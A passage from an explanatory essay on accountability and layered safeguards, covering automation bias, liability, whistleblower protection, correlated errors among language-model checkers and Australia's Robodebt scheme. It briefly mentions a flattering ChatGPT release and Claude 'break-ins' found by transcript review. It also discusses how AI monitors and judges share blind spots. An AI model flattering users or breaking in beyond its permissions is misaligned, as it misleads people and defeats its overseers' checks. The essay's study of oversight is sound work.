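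The aid still helped overall because it was right so often. If people kept responding at the same rates, it would stop helping only if it failed on about a fifth of events. If it failed less often than that, someone who ignored it for fear of blame would make more mistakes in total, though a few missed emergencies could outweigh many routine successes. Accountability should therefore lead people to check the aid but keep using it.

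Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins reports that both omission and commission errors fell. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites this finding in offering accountability as a remedy. It contrasts accountability with training, because a study of software that advises clinicians found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, more so than novices or experts.

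*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test, in which 52 students used an automated aid to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

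The results were less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots. But the researchers looked for this pattern in the pilots only after the main comparison had shown no significant difference, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so being accountable to one more person may add little. The same could be true of doctors who supervise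 a diagnostic model.

Apart from the work on pilots, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, so he ran a small experiment. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interviewer to question them about it, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, including both players' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which he used to measure accountability. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects last. An employee who reviews loan refusals has to stay alert for years, far longer than a student in a laboratory.

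### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one with little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash partly fits this description because, although she broke the rules, the system gave her almost no warning and she had not designed it.

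Ben Green makes a related objection in a 2022 paper on policies that require officials to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

Two cases from Rotner and colleagues suggest when oversight is realistic. A children's hospital in Philadelphia used a secret algorithm to pick out feverish patients who might have sepsis. It found significantly more life-threatening cases than doctors alone, but raised many false alarms. US courts used another secret algorithm, COMPAS, to estimate whether a prisoner would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were twice as likely as White people to receive a medium- or high-risk score. In both cases, a professional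 could overrule the software and was responsible for the decision.

Rotner and colleagues attribute the public's different reactions to the customs of medicine and law. But doctors and judges also differed in what they could check. A doctor who doubted an alert could examine the child, and could start an assessment even when there was no alert. A judge who doubted a score was still responsible for the sentence, but had no comparable way to test what the defendant would do in the next few years, and could not tell from any single case that the errors disproportionately affected Black defendants.

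People can also get worse at overseeing an AI system the longer they use it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* reports a researcher's finding that, over time, people relied more on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A bank that tests its reviewers in their first week could therefore overestimate how many mistakes they will catch a year later.

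The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users and clearer communication from developers. It also warns, based on a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits, that interface design can cause automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

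The bank could collect such evidence by slipping 40 wrong refusals into its reviewers' ordinary work every few months. If they caught only 12, the board would know that human review stops about 30% of these mistakes, and that the bank needs another safeguard or smaller workloads for its reviewers. The head of lending would answer for that figure because she decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

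It still seems fair to hold the reviewer, as the nearest person, accountable for reading the cases she had time to read, and her manager for the rest. The students in the 2000 experiment did better when they expected to account for their work, and a reviewer who can never be at fault has less reason to open the file.

### Do only outside consequences change conduct?

Some critics would say that none of these arrangements addresses the main problem, which is that everyone inside the bank depends on it for a salary. The chief executive can replace the head of the risk team, and directors may hear only what managers choose to tell them. On this view, people change their conduct when outsiders can punish them. Evidence from older industries gives this view considerable support. Injuries fell at Californian workplaces after inspections by officials who could impose penalties, and in Gujarat the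 plants that risked closure made most of the cuts in pollution. Houston's school district stopped using secret scores to dismiss teachers only after their union sued.

Medical malpractice is a harder test, because doctors and hospitals have faced lawsuits for generations. In 2020, Mello and colleagues reviewed research on whether a greater risk of liability is associated with better care. Most of the studies found no association. The research mainly compares stronger and weaker liability, so it can't show what would happen if patients had no right to sue. But it is evidence against the idea that making lawsuits easier to bring or more expensive for defendants will reliably make a service safer.

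One likely reason is that lawsuits are a weak and delayed signal. Many injured patients never sue, insurers usually pay the damages, and a case may end years after the mistake. Suppose a fault in the bank's software costs applicants $10 million a year. If one in 50 victims sues and half of those win full compensation, the bank pays $100,000, or 1% of the harm. A $500,000 repair would be well worth it for the applicants but not for the bank. With AI, an even smaller share of victims may sue, because rejected applicants seldom know the software made a mistake.

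An inspector can order the repair of a particular machine before anyone is hurt. This may explain why California's inspections had an effect that is hard to find in studies of malpractice law, though the two sets of studies measure different things in different industries.

Recent cases involving AI products show that a penalty written into law may not be enforced effectively. New York City can fine employers for failing to publish an audit of their hiring software, but in December 2025 the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective, so employers had little reason to fear a fine. Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after a federal investigation and a recall, even though the company had strong reasons to fix the problem. Outside pressure can make a company try to fix a fault, but the company also needs engineers who know how to fix it.

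The word "only" is also too strong. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT without an order from a court or regulator, although user complaints are also a form of outside pressure. The US airlines' safety programme was voluntary, and the regulator's power to ground airlines played mostly a background role. Outside consequences seem to work best when they are likely, prompt and tied to a specific fault, and when someone inside the organisation has the authority and knowledge to respond.

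### Employees who raise concerns

Regulators and courts often depend on employees to learn that something is wrong. Rotner and colleagues describe staff at AI organisations who protested against harmful products, some of whom lost their jobs for it. They endorse proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University. Under these proposals, employees would have a right to know what they are working on and to refuse the work without retaliation, and the organisation would protect those who raise ethical concerns or blow the whistle in the public interest.

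Tetlock and Mellers give a reason to combine such protection with outcome accountability. A dissenter whose colleagues dismiss her as careless suffers immediately, but proof that she was right may take years. She has more reason to speak if the organisation will later check whether she was right and compensate her if she was.

US aviation offers the best evidence that protecting people who report problems brings those problems to light. Pilots who could report their own mistakes without punishment revealed that crews were learning to ignore ground-proximity warnings. Few outside inspectors would have found this, because a crew is unlikely to ignore a warning with an inspector in the cockpit. At Boeing, by contrast, employees who represented the regulator did not pass on the worrying simulator result for the 737 MAX. Stronger protection might have changed that, but they may not have understood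 how much the result mattered.

Raising a concern is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering update said so, but the company released it anyway. Under the bank's scheme, the risk team would receive such an objection and could block the release until someone had looked into it.

### Do companies with these structures have fewer incidents?

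Microsoft's committee for staff concerns, AETHER, dates from 2018. The company expected people to dismiss it as publicity, so it required senior leaders to take part directly. Employees from different backgrounds advised on difficult cases and helped write policy with the company's lawyers. Any employee could raise a concern through a phone line called "Ask AETHER".

But neither Rotner and colleagues nor Saeri and colleagues link a company's AI governance to the number of people its systems harm. Simply comparing companies would be misleading, because companies with ethics committees tend to be large and have more users to harm, and a phone line for concerns brings in reports that other companies never receive. The board committee meetings promised under the White House accord won't show whether governance reduces harm either, since all the companies aim to hold them by the same date.

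A company could test this on its own products by letting its risk team block releases in half of its product groups, chosen at random, and only advise the rest. After two years, it could compare confirmed harm per million uses in the two halves, using the same staff to investigate complaints in both. Less harm in the groups subject to the veto would be evidence that the power to block releases reduces harm. If those groups had only released products later, the company would know how much delay the veto caused.

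## Do several safeguards together add up?

A risk team that can block releases will still miss some faults. The failure catalogues therefore recommend several checks at once, so that each might catch what the others miss.

### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each hole is a weakness. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random, and people get hurt when a hole in every slice lines up. Some holes are mistakes by front-line staff. Others are what Reason called latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*.

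Suppose three checks miss 10%, 20% and 30% of a system's faults. If the checks are independent, a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then only 0.6% of the faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006).

Suppose that 5% of the faults are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because all three use the same flawed test data, and that the stated miss rates hold for the other 95%. The share of faults that gets past all three checks is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 5.6%, which is about nine times the earlier share. Part of the increase is because each check is now slightly worse overall, missing 14.5%, 24% and 33.5% of all faults. But independent checks with those rates would let through only about 1.2%, so most of the increase is because the checks miss the same faults.

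A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help. If it missed 10% of the visible faults and all the invisible ones, the share of faults getting through would fall only from 5.6% to 5.1%. A check that caught only half of the visible faults but also half of the invisible ones would cut it to 2.8%.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested whether independent work produces independent mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted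 each program only after it passed 200 tests.

The researchers then ran each version on a million simulated cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

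Some of the students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the vertex in the middle. Every common fault the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap.

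By the published counts, majority voting would still have cut failures by roughly 95%. An average version failed on about 700 of the million cases, while in an average group of three, two or more versions failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety, although adding the extra versions would still have been the right decision.

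The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs. Their result has since become more relevant because language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce and people are experimenting with the method again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

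### Language models share mistakes too

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, as Anthropic did when it had Claude search transcripts for break-ins by Claude. A checker from a different company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large set of results, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

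Even a large panel of AI models can share the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes under a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

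"Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading. That explanation works less well for law exams. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

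Mixing model families may help less than buyers expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly.

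How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). For example, if each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.35, both accept 9.6%. Reducing the correlation to 0.25 lowers this to 8.0%, while keeping it at 0.35 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.7%. A company choosing a second model to audit its first should therefore look for accuracy as well as a different maker.

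### Robodebt

Human institutions can also miss the same problem, in their case because they get their information from the same people. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 despite the safeguards of legal advice, senior officials, an ombudsman and a tribunal.

The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. A computer compared the income they had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the computer spread the income evenly over the period and calculated any overpayment from that average. Suppose a woman received benefits while out of work for half the year, then earned $26,000 in the other half. Her average would be $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The department could then demand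 back money she had been entitled to.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated why nobody had stopped this. The table draws on its findings and recommendations.

| Layer | What it knew | Why it did not stop the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | In 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials left the advice out of the proposal to cabinet |
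| Senior officials at Human Services | A pilot suggested that 60% of planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts | They concentrated on completing reviews and saving money |
| Cabinet committee | The proposal promised no change in how officials assessed income | The proposal did not disclose the averaging or the legal problem |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Had doubts about the scheme's legality in 2017 | Officials misled his office, and he did not use all his powers |
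| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Heard individual appeals | A ruling settled one person's case and might never reach senior officials |

The best chance to stop the scheme came in 2017. After heavy public criticism, Human Services paused it in January, and the Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry. Officials at Social Services told his office that Human Services had changed the plan to address the 2014 legal concerns. They withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that this was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another, at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corruption.

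Even so, the Ombudsman's office could have done more. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had still doubted the advice he received and should have referred the department to a tribunal. His draft report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version left them out and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services then resumed the scheme.

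Social Services received outside legal advice in August 2018 but did not pass it on. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the Royal Commission thought this advice should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, sooner. When Human Services did so in 2019, he advised that averaging alone gave no proper legal basis for a debt. That November, the government abandoned debts based only on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

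Reason's model, in which the holes in each layer move randomly, fits Robodebt poorly because officials deliberately weakened two of the layers. Cabinet and the Ombudsman both depended on what the departments told them, and officials left the 2014 legal advice out of the cabinet proposal and later misrepresented it to the Ombudsman. The courts were harder to mislead in this way but could act only when someone brought a dispute. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that the Ombudsman should have filled that gap, since he could start an investigation himself. Robodebt can't show how often such layers fail, though, because schemes that lawyers stop early don't lead to royal commissions.

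The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended attaching relevant legal advice to cabinet proposals and obliging officials to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place, and thinks they should prevent the same misconduct. Its report is evidence that the changes were adopted, which is the first rung of the evidence ladder, but its view that they should prevent misconduct is a forecast.

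### When one checker relies on another

A safeguard can do harm if its approval reassures everyone else. Human Services had already paused Robodebt when the Ombudsman's report gave it a reason to carry on. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reports that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and one of the four people cleared, later said he had "relied upon, and followed" his department's advice. Ministers can't check every legal opinion themselves, but a minister who relies entirely on officials adds no protection against their mistakes.

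In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether people make less effort when someone else checks the same work. Volunteers searched simulated breast scans for hidden letters, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

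| Average | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image, whole experiment | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors, but the difference between second inspectors and people working alone could be due to chance. The pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as one person. In another experiment, where second inspectors saw no marks, neither inspector slackened and the pairs did equally well. Each group had only about 20 people, who worked for about an hour, so the study can't show what happens after years of routine double-checking.

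In other arrangements, the second person can add nothing. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time as a partner. Each checked fewer of the automation's decisions than people working alone, and together they covered no more than one person did. Hiding the first result from the second checker seems sensible, particularly when the second checker is busy with other tasks.

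Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of sound releases, and any one of them can block a release, together they will block about 14% of sound releases (1 − 0.95³). Managers who see too many needless delays may start to overrule correct rejections too.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

The best way to address these problems is to choose layers that use different data and methods, run by people who answer to different people. For Robodebt, one check could have compared a sample of debts with payslips, which show what people earned in each fortnight. Experienced staff could have worked out the same debts by hand. A lawyer outside both departments could have seen the original advice and reported directly to cabinet. An auditor whom the company doesn't choose or pay is independent in the same way. None of these checks would need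 to be perfect, because each could catch faults that the others miss.

An organisation can measure how often its checks miss the same faults by planting known ones. Suppose a company hides 200 faults among its software's decisions. Human reviewers miss 40 and a language model misses 60. If the two checks were independent, about 12 faults would escape both (0.2 × 0.3 × 200). If 30 escape both, the model has caught only ten of the 40 that the reviewers missed, or 25%, although it catches 70% of faults overall. The company would do better to look for a different kind of second check than to buy another similar model.

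Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images, mainly to help screeners notice the rare real ones. For language models, Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give two models contradictory claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

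Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of fault that nobody has imagined. Testers would have to plant about 500 faults, and have every one caught, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% escape every check. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. The tests should also track whether someone stops the release after a planted fault is found, because government lawyers noticed Robodebt's central fault before it began and the scheme still went ahead.
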